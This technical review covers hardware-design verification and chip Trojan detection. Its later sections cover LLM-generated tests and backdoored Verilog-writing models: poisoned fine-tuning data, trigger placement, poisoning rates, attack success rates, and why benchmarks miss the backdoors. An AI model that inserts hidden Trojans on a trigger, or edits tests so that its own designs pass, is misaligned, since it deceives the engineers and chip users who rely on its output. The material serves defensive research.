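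These problems are an imperfect guide to industrial practice. Many come from software or communication protocols, and a chip company can let a tool run for days. But companies also have much bigger designs, and Landoll says that formal tools can't process one approaching billions of gates all at once. For designs that large, Siemens combines proof with structural analysis, which looks for connections that shouldn't exist, such as those between the block that holds a chip's keys and the rest of the chip.

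When a design is too large for a formal tool to prove, engineers usually make the problem smaller. They shrink a memory, cut the number of cycles checked, or remove a block and let its outputs take any value. Removing a block is safe for the rest of the proof, since the tool then checks more behaviours than the real block has, but the proof no longer covers anything inside the block. A tool that runs out of time returns "inconclusive", and a team in a hurry may be tempted to treat that as a pass if no failure appeared in the first thousand cycles.

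A recent result in complexity theory doesn't change this. Many formal tools translate the check into SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Here, such values describe a run that breaks the assertion. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the hardest cases of SAT take time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables *n*.

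Both new algorithms overtake existing methods only on inputs too large for any computer to store. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination on any input that fits in a computer's memory. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) puts the break-even point for Anthropic's algorithm at about $2^{33858}$ clauses for one relatively easy class of formulas, then improves the method to lower it to about $2^{420}$. The observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms. SAT may also still be very hard in theory. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) argues that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible, and it would still rule out any algorithm that runs in time $2^{n^{0.99}}$. Verification engineers therefore have the same solvers as before,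 which often do well on real circuits for reasons that worst-case theory doesn't capture.

### Equivalence with a corrupted reference

An equivalence checker can connect two designs to the same inputs and compare their outputs. Hu and colleagues do this with a circuit called a miter, whose single output bit turns on if the designs ever disagree. If a tool proves that the bit stays off, the designs agree on every input. But this proof does not reveal a Trojan already in the reference design, such as the one that Basu and colleagues' modified synthesis tool put into the RTL.

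A company that buys a block may have nothing trustworthy to compare it with. Nahiyan and colleagues point out that the buyer has no "golden" version, meaning a copy known to be clean. The buyer could write the block again from the specification and compare the two, but it bought the block to avoid that work.

The meaning of "agree" also varies. In the strictest form, the logic between matching registers has to compute the same functions. A looser form allows the registers to differ but requires the same outputs in every clock cycle. Hu and colleagues use a still looser form, which requires the same results but not necessarily in the same cycle, because they compare two circuits generated from the same C++ program. In one example, a compact circuit reuses a multiplier and an adder in every cycle, while a large one performs all the steps of the program's loop in parallel.

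A comparison that ignores timing can't detect a circuit that has become slower or one that leaks a secret through how long it takes. Any equivalence check also permits whatever behaviour the reference leaves open, so if the RTL doesn't specify what happens for some input, the netlist can do anything for that input and still count as equivalent.

### Following a secret through the circuit

Functional checks look at whether an output has the right value. To find a leak, an engineer needs to know whether a secret can affect an output that it shouldn't affect. Let *O* be the outputs that outsiders may see, leaving out the encrypted text itself, *x* the public inputs and *k* the key. The circuit keeps the key from those outputs if

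$$O(x, k) = O(x, k') \quad \text{for all } x, k, k'$$

Checking this condition requires comparing two runs that differ only in the key. Testing a single run isn't enough, because a blinking status light looks normal until someone sees that changing the key changes the pattern.

Ordinary assertions are an awkward way to check for leaked secrets. Nahiyan and colleagues tested an assertion from earlier research, under which an output must never equal a secret bit or its opposite. They applied it to an input and an output with no path between them in C17, a six-gate benchmark, and the tool still reported a leak. Two bits are always either equal or opposite, so the assertion as they wrote it fails on any circuit. This is a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that the tool was free to set the other inputs.

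Information-flow checking attaches a mark, usually called a taint, to the secret and follows it through the gates. Take an AND gate with inputs *a* and *b*, whose output is 1 only if both are 1. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ record whether each input carries the taint, the output's taint is

$$o_t = (a_t \land b_t) \lor (a_t \land b) \lor (b_t \land a)$$

Suppose an AND gate has two inputs, a key bit *a* and a public bit *b*. The taint passes through only when *b* is 1, because the output then equals the key bit. When *b* is 0, the output is 0 whatever the key is. An engineer taints the whole key and uses a formal tool to check whether the taint can ever reach, for example, the status light. The engineer needs no list of expected values, because the check doesn't depend on what the light should be doing.

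Taint tracking can also be used in reverse to detect sabotage. The password counter should depend only on its reset and enable inputs and its current value. If the engineer taints all other inputs and the taint reaches the counter, something is interfering with it. However, a slow adder passes this test because information flows through it as it should.

Information-flow checking has the weaknesses of the tool that runs it. In simulation, taint spreads only along the paths that the inputs activate, so the check misses a leak whose rare trigger never fires. A formal tool can find such a leak, but it is limited in how many clock cycles and how large a design it can analyse. Nahiyan and colleagues describe two further problems. The key is supposed to influence the encrypted text, so a simple taint check accepts a Trojan that leaks the key through that output. In test mode, the chain that links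 the flip-flops for factory testing spreads taint from one to the next until nearly everything is tainted.

The engineer also has to know which parts of the circuit to check. Nahiyan and colleagues used Cadence's information-flow tool to check whether a key bit could reach any output of two benchmark circuits containing Trojans. The tool reported no such flow, because these Trojans send the key into an internal register and leak it through the chip's power use. The Trojan that Yang and colleagues used, which copies a module's input into an extra register, would present the same difficulty.

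Nahiyan and colleagues proposed a method based on the software that generates factory tests. That software works out how a stuck wire would show up at a point that test equipment can observe. They treat a key bit as the stuck wire, list every place where its value becomes visible, and pick out those that don't feed the encrypted text. For Trojans that leak through the encrypted text, they look for suspiciously short routes from the key. The method flagged all 12 of the key-leaking benchmarks in their table, taking between 1.5 seconds and about six minutes on each. These included the Trojan with the delayed payload, which took two seconds longer than the original. The test software can set flip-flops directly, so it doesn't have to wait for a delay to run out. Setting them directly also means that it may report a route that the running circuit would never open, so an engineer has to sort the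 real leaks from the rest.

These checks start from a list of secrets. Hasan and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally compiled such lists by hand, and that much research assumes the list exists. If a key also passes through a temporary register that nobody listed, a check that starts elsewhere may miss it.

### Earlier searches for suspicious logic

Around 2010, researchers began to look for Trojans by their behaviour, which didn't require a list of secrets or a trusted copy. A Trojan has to go unnoticed during testing, so they searched for logic that did very little. Nahiyan and colleagues summarise three of these methods, including unused circuit identification (UCI) and VeriTrust. UCI, by Hicks and colleagues, used the coverage report to flag parts of a design that the tests never used. VeriTrust, by Zhang and colleagues, looked for signals that the circuit's normal inputs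 do not drive, because these could be inputs to a trigger.

FANCI, by Waksman and colleagues, looked for inputs with very little influence on an output. An input's influence can be measured as the share of input combinations for which flipping it changes the output. In a gate that outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ, each input has an influence of 1. In a 24-bit comparison, a bit matters only when the other 23 already match, so its influence is $2^{-23}$, or about 1 in 8 million. A tool can flag an input with so little influence without setting off the trigger.

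Harmless logic can look malicious because it can also have inputs that rarely affect an output. In a 64-bit counter, the lowest bit affects the next value of the top bit only when the 62 bits between them are all ones, so its influence is $2^{-62}$. An engineer therefore has to review what the detection tool flags, and a long list of false alarms soon makes any reviewer less attentive.

Other researchers later showed that Trojans could get past all three methods. *Design for Assurance* (2023) discusses a Trojan in an AES circuit that relies on don't-care conditions, combinations of internal values that never occur in normal operation. Functional verification misses it, and methods such as FANCI find it hard to detect because its signals switch constantly, like those of ordinary logic. A newer method in the same work located the 128 small logic tables that made up the Trojan. Methods like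 UCI and FANCI are still useful for flagging odd logic, but when they flag nothing, that is only weak evidence that a design is clean.

### The VeriChat demonstration

*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Florida, demonstrates several of these checks working together on one planted Trojan. The paper describes an assistant that answers hardware security questions from a library of 28,221 papers and runs open-source design tools on files the user uploads. A language model, GPT-4o or GPT-5, interprets the results and writes the testbench and assertions.

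The test design was an AES S-box, the part of the encryption circuit that replaces each byte with another from a fixed table. Saha and colleagues added a Trojan triggered by three particular bytes in a row. It then sends out one key bit per clock cycle for eight cycles, through an output meant for a status light. Three bytes make 24 bits, so the chance of triggering it is the 6 in 100 million per cycle worked out above.

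In the scenario, a user who doesn't know about the Trojan asks what could be wrong with a block from an outside supplier, then asks for a full analysis. As expected, the syntax check found no errors or warnings, since a Trojan can be valid Verilog.

Next, the assistant synthesised the block and counted its flip-flops. Seven had no purpose in an S-box: two tracked progress through the trigger sequence, one recorded that the Trojan was armed, three counted the leaked bits, and one drove the status light. The assistant noted that the light had no structural connection to the S-box's main data path. This check didn't require triggering the Trojan, but it relied on the S-box being tiny and having well-known contents. Seven extra flip-flops would go unnoticed in a processor with millions of them.

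The language model wrote a simulation testbench that applied random bytes, then a sequence that nearly matched the trigger, and finally the trigger with a known key. The key bits appeared on the status light over the next eight cycles. The S-box gave correct results for the random and near-matching inputs, so the block would have passed a conventional testbench.

The simulation activated the Trojan because the testbench contained the exact trigger, which the model presumably read in the uploaded code. Some of the Trojan's registers had names that gave away their purpose, such as "trojan_armed". A real attacker would choose less revealing names, and the model couldn't read the RTL if the supplier encrypted it. The simulation therefore confirmed a suspicion that came from the code, and is little evidence of whether the model could find a trigger it couldn't see.

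The formal check took three attempts. The model's first assertions covered the Trojan's own internal signals and failed trivially. The second set included a check on the S-box's output, and that check failed too. The third set kept only the requirement that the status light stay off, and the tool reported a violation at step 1. Saha and colleagues present this violation as mathematical proof of the leak.

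In that last result, a circuit starting from reset couldn't have received the three-byte trigger by step 1, so the tool most likely began from arbitrary register values, some of which the circuit may never reach. In that case the proof shows that the light can turn on from some state, but not that an attacker can bring the circuit to that state. Starting from arbitrary values might also explain why the check on the S-box's output failed in the second attempt although the simulated output was correct. The leak is real, since the simulation showed it directly. The formal result would be stronger if the violating run started from reset and included the three trigger bytes.

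Help Net Security points out that the same team planted and found the Trojan, so the demonstration shows only that the workflow functions on a known implant. Saha and colleagues also report no run on a clean S-box, so they don't show how often the assistant would raise a false alarm. The assistant's written answers also need checking, because a human expert judged only 87.73% of its factual claims correct in a separate test of 40 questions.

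## When AI writes both the design and its tests

The language model in the VeriChat demonstration read the code under test before it wrote the testbench and assertions, and platforms such as Cognichip's also write the circuit. A test can catch a mistake only if the behaviour it checks for differs from what the design does, so catching mistakes depends heavily on where the model gets the expected behaviour.

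### Tests from the specification, the code or both

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoBench, which writes a testbench in stages. The model lists the situations to test, writes a Verilog driver that applies the inputs, and then writes a checker in Python, which language models usually handle better than Verilog. According to *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), this raised pass@1 by 57% compared with asking for the whole testbench at once. *AutoVeriFix* (2025) takes a similar approach to correcting designs. A model writes a software version of the circuit from the specification, then revises the Verilog wherever the two behave differently. More than 80% of the resulting designs were correct on the benchmarks of the time.

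Zheng and colleagues distinguish between systems that generate assertions before the RTL exists and systems that generate them after. A model that has only the specification can't copy a mistake from the code, but it has to guess signal names and exact timing. For example, a specification may require a block to acknowledge each request but leave out which signal does this and in which clock cycle. The RTL contains both details, but a model that reads it may treat whatever the code does as a requirement.

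Many systems therefore use both the specification and the RTL. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) sensibly require that the behaviour an assertion demands always come from the specification. They give the model an excerpt of the RTL only so that it can learn signal names, how the signals connect and when a requirement applies.

### A counter that wraps at the wrong value

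Suppose the specification is for a counter that runs from 0 to 9 and then returns to 0. One model writes RTL that compares the count with 10 instead of 9, so the counter cycles through eleven values instead of ten. Another model then reads the RTL and writes the assertion "If the count is 10 and enable is on, the next count is 0".

A formal tool will prove this assertion. The pass isn't vacuous, because the count does reach 10. A testbench derived from the same code would have 0 to 10 as its expected values, and it could run every line of the design without finding a mismatch. An assertion taken from the specification would require a count of 9 to be followed by 0. The tool would refute that assertion with a short counterexample in which the counter is reset, enable stays on for ten ticks, and the count reaches 10.

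Mutation testing, a common way to grade tests, doesn't solve the problem. It plants a small bug in each of many copies of a design and counts how many copies fail the tests. If a mutation changes the faulty counter's 10 to 11, the copy fails the test derived from the RTL, as it should. If a mutation changes the 10 to 9, which repairs the counter, the copy also fails, and mutation testing counts the correct design as another caught bug.

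Faulty code can mislead models in practice too. In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a specification together with RTL with five planted bugs. On some designs, including a small cipher, the model's assertions caught more of the bugs than when it had correct RTL, presumably because it detected where the code and specification disagreed. It did much worse on larger designs, such as the openMSP430 processor, where Wu and colleagues suggest it followed the faulty code instead of the specification.

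### How many bugs the generated tests catch

Early results show models doing poorly at writing tests for chip designs. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced CVDP, a benchmark that about 35 hardware engineers wrote from scratch. Eight models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, got one attempt at each problem, without any tools. They passed 13–25% of the problems that asked for test inputs, 5–23% of those that asked for assertions and 3–11% of those that asked for a checker. The models often failed to produce valid testbench code.

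Some models still write testbenches that fail to compile. In *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation*, Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, write testbenches for about 115,000 problems in a single pass, and 71.3% compiled.

In a separate experiment on VerilogEval's 156 problems, the same model could revise each testbench up to five times. Huang and colleagues ran the resulting testbenches on 3,046 designs, roughly half of them incorrect. The testbenches classified about 91% of the designs correctly but passed 242 incorrect ones, about one in six of all the incorrect designs. A template-based method caught 193 of these 242, but it had the advantage of comparing each design with a trusted reference, which real projects usually lack.

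*AssertLLM2* tested assertions on 83 open-source designs, all with at least 200 lines of RTL. Six models wrote assertions from the specification alone, three times per design. Wu and colleagues kept the assertions that a formal tool could prove on the correct design, then tried them on 20 versions of that design, each with one planted bug.

| Model | Valid syntax | Assertions proven on the correct design, average per run | Bugs caught, average run | Bugs caught, three runs merged |
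|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 21 of 38 | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 22 of 30 | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 13 of 20 | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 89% | 13 of 22 | 9.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 78% | 8 of 18 | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 89% | 5 of 13 | 5.1% | 8.0% |

These models could write valid assertions, and many were true of the correct design, but few would fail if the design had a bug. For the three commercial models, more than 60% of the logic fed into signals that the assertions mentioned, but the proofs relied on only 20–23% of the logic. All six models date from 2025 and worked without feedback from tools, so the table probably understates what a current agent can do.

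*Verify the Verifier* used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on four blocks from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip with mature testbenches written by its developers. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini plant 564 single-line bugs, and 241 passed every test. Many of the 241 were duplicates, had no effect on the outputs or were never triggered, so that figure overstates the weakness of the tests. Filtering left 68 bugs that changed the block's behaviour during the tests without causing a failure. For example, one testbench discarded any pulse whose length differed from the expected one, so it never reported a bug that changed the length.

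Claude then received the specification and a record of every signal in the passing tests, but not the code, and described anything that seemed to contradict the specification. Next, it received the RTL excerpt and wrote matching assertions, which confirmed 41 of the 68 bugs. When Claude had only the specification and the signal declarations, its assertions caught 11, though it also had fewer attempts, one per block instead of one per bug.

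In the full system, 167 assertions reached the formal tool. Of these, 71 failed on the buggy design and held on the original, while 86 were wrong, meaning they failed on the original too. The other 10 were vacuous, undecided, or held on both versions. Most of the wrong assertions accurately restated a documented requirement that OpenTitan's code doesn't follow. A real project has no bug-free original to filter these out, so an engineer would have to review them.

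Human-written tests are sometimes weak. *NotSoTiny* (2025) examined the testbenches that came with existing hardware projects and found that AI-written code that was valid Verilog passed them 95–97% of the time. The median testbench covered about 67% of the design, and the median project had one assertion.

### When the writer and the checker share a mistake

Suppose a model gets 10% of blocks wrong and an independent checker misses 10% of those errors. Then 1% of all blocks are wrong and accepted. Now suppose the checker shares some of the writer's mistakes and always misses those. If *e* is the writer's error rate, *m* the share of errors that an independent checker misses, and *s* the share of errors that the two have in common, the proportion of blocks that are wrong and accepted is

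$$P = e\,[\,s + (1 - s)\,m\,]$$

With *e* and *m* at 10%, 2.8% of blocks are wrong and accepted if the writer and checker share a fifth of the errors, 5.5% if they share half, and 10% if they share all of them. If errors are independent, adding a second checker cuts this rate from 1% to 0.1%. But if every checker shares the same fifth of the writer's errors, the rate stays at or above 2% however many checkers there are.

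An ambiguous specification can lead two models to make the same mistake. If the counter's specification said only "counts to ten", both models could decide that the count should include 10. Even a test written from the specification would then confirm the fault. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) gives a real example, a circuit that collects eight bits arriving one at a time. The specification allows the "valid" signal to turn on with the eighth bit or one cycle later, but the benchmark's testbench accepts only the later timing. The paper's system audits whether its own reading is faithful to the specification, but it can't detect the problem this way because both readings are faithful.

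Gaps in knowledge may matter more. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) sorted errors by cause and traced most of them to missing knowledge of hardware design rather than faulty reasoning. A model that doesn't know how a bus protocol handles a situation when it writes the circuit is unlikely to know when it writes the test. Writing the checker in Python helps with the quirks of Verilog, but it doesn't give the model the hardware knowledge it lacks.

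Automatic repair can also hide a useful disagreement between a design and its test. If a model wrote both the design and the expected outputs, a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong, so Huang and colleagues call verdicts in this setting inherently unreliable. *VeriCoder* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to prepare training examples and, when a design failed its test, prompted the model to change "either the design or the test (or both)". The prompt also asked for correctness, but the simulator could confirm only that the revised design and test agreed.

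A compromised model is a worse problem than an uncompromised one that misreads the specification. It can insert a Trojan with a rare trigger and still write ordinary tests, because those tests are unlikely to set off the trigger. For the same reason, a checker that misses 10% of accidental bugs may miss nearly all Trojans, even if it is uncompromised and fully independent of the model that wrote the design.

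### Why a public score says little about trust

A company choosing a model will probably look at its benchmark scores. These may partly reflect memorised answers if benchmark problems or their answers ended up in the model's training data, which is called contamination.

*VeriContaminated* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models for signs that they had already seen the problems in two Verilog benchmarks, VerilogEval and RTLLM. The first method was to draw 50 answers to each problem and measure how similar they were, since a memorised answer tends to come out almost the same every time. The second was to examine the 20% of text fragments to which the model gave the lowest probability. Even these should be fairly probable if the model has seen the text before.

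Both methods flagged 97–100% of the problems for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but they often disagreed for other models. On RTLLM, the similarity method flagged 24% of the problems for LLaMA 2 and 78% for CodeQwen 1.5, while the probability method flagged 84% and 10%. Both methods are indirect. A model will also give confident and similar answers to a problem it finds easy, and there are few sensible ways to write a small counter. The figures near 100% are therefore good reason to suspect memorisation, but they don't show how much of a score comes from it.

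Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence in two public Verilog training sets, RTLCoder and VeriGen, which contained code closely resembling the benchmarks' reference solutions. They also asked LLaMA 3.1 for an eight-bit adder before and after fine-tuning on such data. The original model got the carry wrong, while the fine-tuned model produced a correct adder structured much like the reference.

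Scores tend to fall on newer problems. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B had a pass@1 of 89.6% on VerilogEval's second version and 42.9% on the code-writing problems in the newer CVDP. CVDP is also meant to be harder, so contamination explains at most part of the gap. Knechtel and colleagues recommend private benchmarks that keep changing, which would make memorisation less useful.

Benchmarks can also contain faulty tests. Huang and colleagues found a timing flaw in VerilogEval's testbenches that made some correct designs fail. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* identifies three benchmark problems whose testbenches contradict their specifications, so a design that follows the specification can't pass. Some systems pass despite such faults by revising a design with feedback from the same testbench that later scores it. According to *Formally-Verifiable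 and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026), even models without access to the tests passed more of the defective problems than a method that proved each design against a formal contract. This may be because the benchmark's answers were in the models' training data.

Even a clean benchmark with correct tests would measure only how well a model handles ordinary requests. A backdoored model handles those normally, so it could score as well as one without a backdoor.

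### Whether separate models and better tools help

The natural remedy is to have a different model check the design. This should help catch random mistakes, but nobody appears to have measured how often two models misread the same hardware specification in the same way.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) comes closest to testing whether AI designers and reviewers share errors. It found that language models reviewing RTL rarely missed bugs. Most of the faulty designs in its main test were real failures by Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of models, so the reviewers evidently didn't share many of that family's errors. But an older model's mistakes are easier to catch than an equally capable model's. The benchmark also left out tasks with incomplete or contradictory specifications, which are among the most likely to produce a shared misreading. The reviewers also routinely rejected correct RTL, which in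 an automatic loop could lead an agent to make needless changes to a working design.

*Verify the Verifier* also used different models, with GPT-4o-mini planting bugs in working code and Claude finding them. Claude's success shows that it can find departures from a specification. It does not show that the two models would interpret an unclear specification differently, because the bugs were deliberate changes rather than misreadings of the specification.

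Another approach is to check the testbench against several designs. CorrectBench, a successor to AutoBench, has a model write imperfect designs from the same specification and looks for scenarios in which the testbench's verdicts on them are suspicious. This can expose a one-off error in the testbench. But if most of the designs contain the same misreading of the specification, the comparison will make a testbench that shares it look correct.

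Feedback from tools can make generated tests more thorough than human-written ones. *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026) describes a bridge between two on-chip buses that sometimes repeated a completed transfer. This happened when transfers arrived back to back while the receiving side was making the bridge wait. The manually written testbench had no case for that combination. The generated one did, because its plan listed it as a required corner case, and its checker detected that more transfers had left the bridge than had entered it.

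Formal self-checks can show that a design satisfies its contract, but the model may have misread the specification when it wrote the contract. The checks are more useful for finding weak tests. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) plants bugs in the design and strengthens the checks based on the bugs they miss. Trivial assertions are then less likely to get through, but an assertion with the wrong wrap value for a counter would still catch planted bugs.

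A checker can also look for disagreements between the specification and the circuit's behaviour. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues ran Claude on the four OpenTitan blocks with no planted bugs, and it reported nine anomalies, all of them genuine contradictions between the documentation and the code. According to one block's documentation, disabling a channel resets it, but the circuit keeps the channel active if it is disabled before the current pattern has finished. A formal tool can confirm that the two disagree, but an engineer has to decide which one is right.

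## Poisoned training data and backdoored Verilog models

The mistakes in generated Verilog described so far were accidents, except for the bugs that researchers planted. An attacker who can alter a model's training data may be able to teach it to produce a particular flaw, and to do so only when a request contains certain wording.

### What makes a model backdoored

Let $M$ be a model fine-tuned on clean data and $M'$ the same model fine-tuned on poisoned data. Each takes a specification $x$ and a module header $h$. Write $x \oplus t$ for a specification with the trigger $t$ inserted, and let $T(y)$ be 1 if the code $y$ contains the attacker's Trojan and 0 if it doesn't. Yang and colleagues require a backdoor to be both effective and stealthy. It is effective if the trigger reliably produces malicious code, which they measure by the attack success rate (ASR) over *N* triggered specifications:

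$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T\big(M'(x_i \oplus t,\, h_i)\big)$$

It is stealthy if the model behaves normally on specifications without the trigger. In symbols, this means

$$\text{pass@1}(M') \approx \text{pass@1}(M) \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T\big(M'(x_i,\, h_i)\big) \approx 0$$

Normal behaviour includes ordinary mistakes. A clean model that solves 40% of benchmark problems sets a target of about 40% for the backdoored one.

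A high ASR doesn't establish a backdoor by itself. Suppose one model writes a Trojan for 90 of 100 triggered requests and for none of 100 ordinary ones, while another writes a Trojan for 90 of 100 in both cases. Both have an ASR of 90%, but the second model is not stealthy, because an engineer could discover the problem by reading a few of its designs.

An attacker plants a backdoor by adding pairs to the training set in which the specification contains the trigger and the code contains the Trojan. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to predict the code from the specification, so the model learns to connect the trigger with the Trojan just as it learns to connect "synchronous reset" with a certain arrangement of registers. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker added.

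A company could test a backdoored model for months without seeing it produce a Trojan. If the model later put one in a circuit, the company could simulate that circuit and still miss the Trojan because the simulation never set off the Trojan's own trigger.

### Why Verilog models are exposed

Developers of Verilog models have much less code to train on than developers of general coding models. *ML For Hardware Design Interpretability* (2025) counts 1.2 million Verilog files on GitHub and 465,000 in SystemVerilog, which extends Verilog, against 95 million for Python and 155 million for Java. The paper attributes the shortage to competition, which discourages chip companies from publishing their designs, and to the smaller number of chip designers. *VeriLadder* (2026), a system for building Verilog training sets, still describes public RTL code as scarce.

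Dataset builders therefore gather code from many places. *VerilogDB* (2025) combines code found by searching GitHub for general hardware keywords with designs from textbooks, university courses and OpenCores, a long-running archive of open-source circuits. *OpenRTLSet* (2026) contains 131,000 modules, some from GitHub and others translated from related languages or generated by high-level synthesis. The GitHub modules can be traced to their origins, so a trainer who learned that an account was malicious could remove that account's files.

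Finding the malicious account is harder. *VeriLadder* compares Verilog datasets by the checks their builders applied, such as whether the code compiles, synthesises and matches its description. None of the checks in the comparison tests for deliberate flaws.

The shortage also pushes companies towards models that somebody else has fine-tuned, which is the starting point for the threat model in *RTLGuard*. Companies that do their own fine-tuning have a related problem. In *SafeTune*, Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) point out that developers short of good data often use datasets assembled or generated quickly, frequently without any security check.

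### RTL-Breaker

*RTL-Breaker* (Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues, November 2024) was the first study of backdoors in models that write hardware code. Researchers had already backdoored models that write software, and others had built detectors. Mankali and colleagues argued that those detectors wouldn't work on hardware code, because they look for software keywords and software weaknesses such as buffer overflows.

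They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B on Verilog from the collection behind VeriGen. Poisoned examples made up 4–5% of the data. For instance, they mixed four or five poisoned samples of a memory module with 95 clean ones. They used GPT-3.5 to reword the prompts and vary the code so that Llama would see many versions of both.

The trigger is in a different place in each of the five case studies: the wording of the request, a comment, a module name, a signal name and a coding construct. A defender who screens only the written specifications in a training set would therefore miss some triggers. Deleting every comment isn't a good remedy either. When Mankali and colleagues tried it, the model's pass@1 fell by a factor of 1.62, presumably because comments help a model learn what the code does.

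In one case, the model wrote the slow adder that Knechtel and colleagues later used as an example. In the others, the circuit malfunctioned for particular inputs. A memory returned a fixed wrong value at one of 256 addresses, a buffer dropped one of the 256 possible data values, and an arbiter, which shares a resource between several users, allocated it unfairly for one of 16 request patterns.

Unlike the slow adder, these Trojans would be easy to catch in simulation. A testbench that reads random addresses and checks the data has a 98% chance of hitting the faulty address within 1,000 reads. Mankali and colleagues concede that later verification may catch such changes, and that a serious attacker would need Trojans with much rarer triggers. They studied whether wording can switch a model to malicious output, and did not try to design harder-to-find Trojans.

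On VerilogEval, two of the backdoored models had pass@1 scores 0.97 and 0.95 times the clean model's. Mankali and colleagues took this as evidence that the benchmark couldn't detect the malicious code, but the models probably never wrote any during the test, because the benchmark's problems rarely use the unusual trigger words. *RTL-Breaker* describes the backdoors as reliable but gives no overall attack success rate, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

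### How often the attack works

Yang and colleagues reported those numbers in February 2026, when they tested their defence, *Semantic Consensus Decoding*. They fine-tuned CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, all open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters. The training set was the 12,000 pairs in RTL-Coder whose code passed a generated testbench. At the default poisoning rate of 5%, about 600 of these pairs were malicious.

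The malicious code was always the extra register that copies a module's input. The trigger was a meaningless token, a harmless-looking sentence or an ordinary adjective of the kind used in *RTL-Breaker*. Each trigger was inserted into all 156 problems of VerilogEval and all 56 of ResBench, a benchmark with somewhat more realistic designs.

Without a defence, the ASR averaged 89% on VerilogEval and 93% on ResBench. No combination of model, trigger and benchmark fell below 82%. On VerilogEval, the average was 90% for the meaningless token and 88% for the adjective, so a natural-sounding trigger worked nearly as well as one that a reviewer would question. An ordinary adjective is also easier for the attacker to get someone to type, because an engineer may use the word anyway.

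The attack succeeded more often at higher poisoning rates. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the average ASR was 45.5% when 1% of the data was malicious, 92% at 5% and 97% at 10%. In a set of 12,000 pairs, these rates mean roughly 120, 600 and 1,200 malicious pairs. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. Across versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, the ASR rose from 78.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% at 14 billion. Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to memorise the association.

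#### What the benchmark scores show

Benchmark scores gave no warning. The table compares the pass@1 of each model after clean fine-tuning with its average after poisoning.

| Model | VerilogEval, clean | VerilogEval, poisoned | ResBench, clean | ResBench, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 35.3% | 35.9% | 48.2% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 42.3% | 41.9% | 51.8% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41.7% | 45.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% |

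Chance alone can easily move a score on 156 problems by four percentage points, and a single ResBench problem is worth almost two points, so the increases don't mean that poisoning improves a model.

The poisoned models were scored on prompts that contained the trigger. The scores therefore show that the malicious code passed the tests about as often as clean code does, as expected of a register that doesn't affect the outputs. The stealth condition requires poisoned models to behave normally on ordinary prompts, which these scores don't directly show. The *RTL-Breaker* scores come closer to testing that.

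A Trojan is useless to the attacker if the design around it doesn't work, and these models failed more than half of the problems. If *A* is the ASR and *P* is the pass rate on the same triggered prompts, the share *B* of answers that both pass the tests and contain the Trojan must satisfy

$$A + P - 1 \;\le\; B \;\le\; \min(A, P)$$

For Qwen2.5-Coder on VerilogEval, *A* is 92% and *P* is 46%, so *B* lies between 38% and 46%. *B* is well below the ASR, but a design team discards the answers that fail the tests. At least 83% of the answers that passed contained the Trojan, if Yang and colleagues calculated both figures from the same answers. An agent that keeps trying until the tests pass would probably deliver a compromised design most of the time.

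### When most of the training data is malicious

In August 2026, *RTLGuard* reported similar success rates from a very different attack. Rezakhani and colleagues had a language model add Trojans, or hidden malicious behaviour, to 5,000 clean designs, sometimes making several versions of one design. The Trojans were meant to change a circuit's function, leak information, shut the circuit down or slow it, and a person checked some of them. The team then fine-tuned four models on 10,000 samples, of which 8,000 contained Trojans and 2,000 were clean.

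| Model | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, poisoned | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.1% | 19.2% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 41.7% | 17.9% | 94% |
| CodeV-R1 | 57.1% | 29.5% | 68% |
| Code Llama-13B | 35.9% | 21.2% | 93% |

A buyer could notice the damage by running VerilogEval on both the public original model and the version for sale. A drop from 57% to 29% would make most buyers choose another model, even if they didn't suspect an attack. The backdoor therefore fails the part of the stealth condition that concerns ordinary performance.

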